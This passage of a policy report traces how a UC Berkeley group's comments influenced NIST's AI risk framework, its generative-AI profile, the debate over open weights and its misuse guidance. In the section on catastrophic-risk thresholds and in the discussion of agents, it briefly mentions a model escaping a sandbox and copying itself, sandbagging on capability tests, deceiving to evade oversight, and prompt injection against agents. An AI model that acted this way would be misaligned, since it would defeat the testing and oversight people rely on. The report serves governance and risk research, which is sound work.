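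The words "abuse or misuse" are almost as good a match. In April 2022, the group first suggested adding them in brackets after "use". NIST left them out of the second draft, the group repeated the suggestion in September, and version 1.0 included them in brackets. GovAI had raised the same issue, but the position of the words suggests that NIST adopted Berkeley's wording.

For changes such as the plural "uses", the match is weaker evidence of the group's influence, because NIST's staff could have noticed without help that general-purpose models have more than one use. The sentence on catastrophic risk is weaker evidence still, because NIST didn't use the passage Berkeley requested, and at least two other organisations were pressing NIST on the same subject. The group may have strengthened the case for including the sentence, but NIST could well have written it without the April letter.

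In the framework documents, NIST describes its use of comments only in general terms. It says that responses to its request for information, three workshops, comments on the drafts and "many small group meetings" all informed version 1.0. A NIST spokesperson told FedScoop that consultations and comments came before the changes in the second draft, such as clearer outcomes and a new section on the framework's audience. None of these statements links a particular change to a particular letter. The small meetings make changes even harder to trace, because a suggestion made in one might not appear in the published comments.

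Other commenters' requests also match the final text. Version 1.0 adds a sentence, beginning "With proper controls", on how AI can reduce inequitable outcomes, and Amazon had requested something similar. The second draft recommended considering "viable alternative systems", which version 1.0 changes to "viable non-AI alternative systems", as the ACLU would have wanted.

Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade annotated NIST's second draft, and several of his notes correspond to later changes. He questioned whether finding "new markets" was a normal benefit of mapping risks, and NIST deleted the phrase. Next to the paragraph containing the sentence on catastrophic risk, he objected that "Prioritization comes from risk measurement, not risk tolerance". In version 1.0, the catastrophic-risk sentence is in a new section on prioritising risks.

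NIST therefore seems to have read the comments closely and accepted specific edits from commenters with quite different interests. This makes it more likely that the passages in the framework that most closely match the Berkeley letters came from them. It also means the group was not unusual in getting its wording into the framework.

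## What did the group ask for when NIST turned to generative AI and dual-use models?

In AI RMF 1.0, NIST allowed for profiles on technologies such as large language models, and the Berkeley group wrote one before the agency did. The group proposed the profile in its 2022 paper and published the first version in November 2023, after more than a year of work and with comments from over 100 people. NIST released its own profile for generative AI in July 2024, so the group could borrow from it for version 1.1, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025).

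### A profile for the largest models

The Berkeley profile is mainly for developers of the largest and most capable foundation models. It also applies to open-source projects, research models and models a company keeps for its own staff, because anyone with access to a model might misuse it. The group excluded small stand-alone systems. It expected the burden on downstream developers to be minimal. In the running example, the bank would need only a few parts of the profile, while the company that supplies its model would need most of them.

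The group named nine steps as the minimum for any developer using the profile:

| Step | AI RMF subcategory |
| --- | --- |
| Go back over the other steps before each major decision to continue | Manage 1.1 |
| Take on the risk work that the company is better placed to do than others in the supply chain | Govern 2.1 |
| Set thresholds for unacceptable risk | Map 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts | Map 1.1 |
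| Identify ways the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 |
| Use red-teaming to find dangerous capabilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 |
| Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 |
| Reduce risks throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Report risk factors to customers, regulators and others | Govern 4.2 |

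Some of these restore requests that NIST had not adopted. Under Map 1.1, for instance, a team that follows the profile lists misuse cases.

The step under Govern 2.1 divides the work between upstream and downstream developers. The company that built the bank's model can test better than any bank whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The bank knows its customers, so it can better test how the chatbot handles their complaints.

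The group also tried the profile out on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, rating each model on each step as high, medium, low or unclear. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) described the trial in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*. They had only public information about finished models, so a poor rating could mean that a company had skipped a step or just that it had published little about it. The trial helped to show what the steps mean for real models, but it could not show whether following them prevents harm.

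### Thresholds for catastrophic risk

Under Map 5.1, the developer looks for factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic. The group's list includes correlated failures, weapons, bias repeated across many systems, damage to democratic processes, a model's ability to manipulate people, and the loss of human control over a model. As an example of lost control, the group described a model that escapes from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and copies itself to another computer.

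Version 1.1 has more on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test of dangerous capabilities. This is a problem for the whole profile because so much of it relies on testing. If a model can sandbag, a test that finds no dangerous capability is much weaker evidence that the model has none.

Under Map 1.5, the developer decides in advance which risks it will not accept. The group quoted NIST's sentence on stopping work when catastrophic risks are present, but went further than NIST by saying that a company's thresholds should also reflect widely recognised views of what is unacceptable to users and society. This makes it harder for a company to pass by tolerating more risk.

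The group also suggested a margin of safety for models that might have unknown abilities. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% yearly chance of a severe failure, and its estimates could be too low by a factor of five. It should then treat an estimate of 0.2% as the limit.

The 1% figure is invented. The profile rules out inadequately mitigated risks with a "substantial probability" of a catastrophic outcome, but the group again gave no number.

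### The letter of February 2024

When NIST asked for help with its tasks under Executive Order 14110, Barrett and colleagues focused on subjects they thought NIST's public working group on generative AI had given little attention.

Many rules, including those in the European Union's draft AI Act, dealt with particular uses, such as critical infrastructure. The group considered this approach valuable for downstream developers but thought it could leave upstream developers without guidance. A model can pick up abilities and faults early in its development, when only the upstream developer can find them. If fifty banks each have to look for the same fault in the same model, they repeat one another's work, and none of them can inspect the training data.

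The letter also dealt with sexual images of real people made without their consent. The group expected watermarks and labels to do little to stop them. It called for platforms to remove the images quickly, for victims to have redress, and for laws against creating and intentionally spreading such images.

Its most contentious advice was about weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers and modify it. Once weights are published or leaked, the developer cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them. Attackers can also remove a model's safeguards more easily when they have its weights. For example, the invented company can close the account of a fraudster who uses its model through its website, but it cannot cut off one who has downloaded the model.

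The group recommended that developers first offer controlled access to a model, and publish its weights only if no substantial risks or harms emerge over a "sufficient time period". It did not specify how long that period should be. It said the most capable models should be tested the longest and most thoroughly, because their dangerous abilities may take time to discover.

### The case for open weights

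Supporters of open weights point out that outside researchers can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission. A bank can run the model on its own machines and keep its customers' data there. A small company can adapt it without depending on a supplier who might raise the price or withdraw the product. They also argue that the only relevant risk is what the model adds to the tools criminals already have.

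The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that promotes open AI, wanted NIST's later guidance on misuse to address open models more clearly. It also objected to focusing only on the initial developers, since many others in the supply chain can help prevent misuse.

The Berkeley group acknowledged the benefits of openness but thought developers could preserve many of them in other ways, such as letting outsiders evaluate a model, publishing more about how it works, or releasing the weights of smaller, less capable models.

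This reply works best for outside scrutiny. An auditor can learn a lot from supervised access, though the developer still decides who gets it. It works less well for the bank that wants to keep data on its own machines, because the bank would have to settle for a weaker model.

Staged release has a weakness too. During the first stage, the developer has safeguards in place and can close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A year without incidents under those conditions is better evidence that the model is safe with its safeguards than that it will be safe once people can remove them. The developer would also need to test the model with its safeguards off.

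### NIST's profile for generative AI

NIST released a draft of its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in April 2024. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) invited comments until 2 June. NIST's list of the comments it received includes one from "UC Berkeley", dated 2 June. The list does not name the comment's authors, and neither their identity nor the comment's text could be established. It may have come from Barrett's group or from someone else at the university.

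The final AI 600-1 is closer to the group's positions than AI RMF 1.0 in at least two respects. NIST advises organisations to consider "foreseeable misuse, abuse, and off-label use" when they plan how to measure risks under Map 1.1. NIST also changed part of its description of unacceptable risk from "catastrophic risks are present" to "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording clearly covers a 1% yearly chance of a failure at fifty banks, which the old wording arguably did not.

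In version 1.1 of their own profile, Barrett and colleagues copied or summarised many of NIST's suggested actions. Under Govern 1.3, for example, they included advice to sort risks into tiers, set minimum thresholds for approving deployment, and plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. They also included NIST's advice to check periodically for capabilities related to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Govern 6.1, they added contract terms that let a customer evaluate its supplier's generative AI. The bank could use these terms to obtain test results from the company that built its model.

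These borrowings show what the group valued in AI 600-1, but they are poor evidence that the group influenced NIST. NIST knew the group's positions, since the group had sent it views during the working group's discussions and recommended its own profile in the February letter. But many other organisations were also commenting.

In *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the control of advanced AI, asked NIST for a separate category for misalignment, where an AI system's objectives or behaviour do not match what people intend. NIST's final list of twelve risk categories does not include misalignment.

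### Guidance on misuse, but not accidents

Executive Order 14110 also led to more specialised guidance on dual-use foundation models, numbered AI 800-1. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then a new body within NIST.

Before training a model, a developer that follows the draft forecasts what it will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. The developer then writes a "threat profile" for each way someone might misuse the model, describing the attacker, the tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. After estimating the likelihood and impact of each misuse, the developer plans safeguards and has a red team try to get past them. If the remaining risk is still too high, the developer should change or delay the release, and in serious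 cases may have to delay development. After release, the developer monitors the model for misuse and publishes regular reports.

The threat profiles are a more thorough version of the misuse cases that the group had asked NIST to add to Map 5.1. The draft is mainly for upstream developers, as the group wanted, but the institute partly met the AI Alliance's objection by adding a section on the roles of others, including cloud providers and app stores.

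The institute's advice on weights drew on both sides of the debate. It suggested that developers consider offering a model through a controlled interface before publishing its weights, much as the February letter had advised, because their options for withdrawing it afterwards are "severely limited". But it also told developers to assess only the risk that a model adds to existing tools, as supporters of open weights wanted. That added risk may be small if people can already download a comparable model. NIST has noted, for example, that the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it released in August 2026. A US developer with a similar model could argue that keeping its own weights private would not make anyone safer.

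The draft differs most from the group's positions in covering only deliberate misuse. A footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. The draft therefore doesn't cover two risks on the invented company's register: the faulty update that misdirects payments at fifty banks, and the unexpected results when engineers use the model to improve its successor.

Loss of control also gets little attention. The executive order gave three examples of what could make a model dual-use: helping non-experts with weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The institute included all three in its own definition, but its appendices on particular kinds of misuse cover only chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

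MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted the first draft's focus on misuse and called for future guidance on accidents and misalignment. A narrow document can be more detailed, and US AISI referred readers to the AI RMF and AI 600-1 for other risks. But the AI RMF has nothing for unintended catastrophes comparable to the draft's threat profiles.

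There is no known comment from the Berkeley group on either draft of AI 800-1. The institute's January 2025 draft and version 1.1 of the group's profile, published the same month, both include a margin of safety, but engineers in other fields already used such margins. Other organisations could also claim some credit for the changes. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed several changes that matched its own earlier feedback.

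### Making the standards mandatory

In 2021, the group already doubted that voluntary guidance would be enough. By December 2023, Barrett and colleagues were calling on governments to make standards mandatory for developers of foundation models and to give regulators the authority and money to enforce them. The standards would include evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk.

They pointed to the upheaval in OpenAI's leadership the month before as evidence that voluntary commitments are fragile when they depend on the support of executives. Competition also makes such commitments fragile. A developer that spends six extra months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, but this matters less if the law requires both to test. The group praised two bipartisan bills in Congress that took a standards-based approach, but neither became law.

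The main difficulty is that the methods are immature. In their profile, Barrett and colleagues described best practices for foundation models as "relatively nascent" and planned to update their guidance, perhaps every year. Legislators rarely work that fast, and a law could keep an inadequate test in use for years. Some of the steps would also be hard to enforce. A regulator can easily check whether a company held a red-teaming exercise, but not whether its model has a "substantial chance" of pursuing the wrong objective. Regulators might therefore focus on the exercise and overlook the risk.

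The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets obligations for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category the group treats as roughly equivalent to dual-use foundation models. The group published a mapping between its profile and the Act to help developers comply.

### NIST's guidance in late 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the AI Safety Institute released its second draft of AI 800-1. The institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act as a basis for the guidance, and the revocation did not affect that law, but it is unclear whether NIST ever finished the document. Some secondary websites describe it as final, but the latest known official version is the second draft.

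The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be acting head. NIST now calls the center CAISSI, in line with its switch to the term "super intelligence".

NIST is still revising the AI RMF. The White House ordered deletions that do not include the sentence on catastrophic risk, but NIST could still remove it. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the AI Action Plan, along with national security evaluations and research on how to evaluate AI models.

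NIST has also started work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It asked for public input on their security, and the Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised the request and the replies. NIST's questions covered attacks on agents, such as hidden instructions in material an agent reads. They also covered agents that could undermine security through "misaligned objectives" without being attacked. This includes some of what AI 800-1 left out, though only as a security problem. The most common view in the replies, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents.

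In November, NIST (2026) published a draft that classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments due by 18 December 2026. The centre is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its users. It has announced practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and their title suggests that NIST may now be giving more attention to accidents.

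In version 1.1 of its profile, the Berkeley group had listed agents as a subject for future versions. I could not establish whether Barrett or CLTC has sent NIST comments on agents, or on anything else since January 2025.

In August 2026, White House officials finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until they publish it, outside researchers cannot check whether it covers catastrophic risks or suggest changes to its wording, as the Berkeley group did with NIST's drafts.
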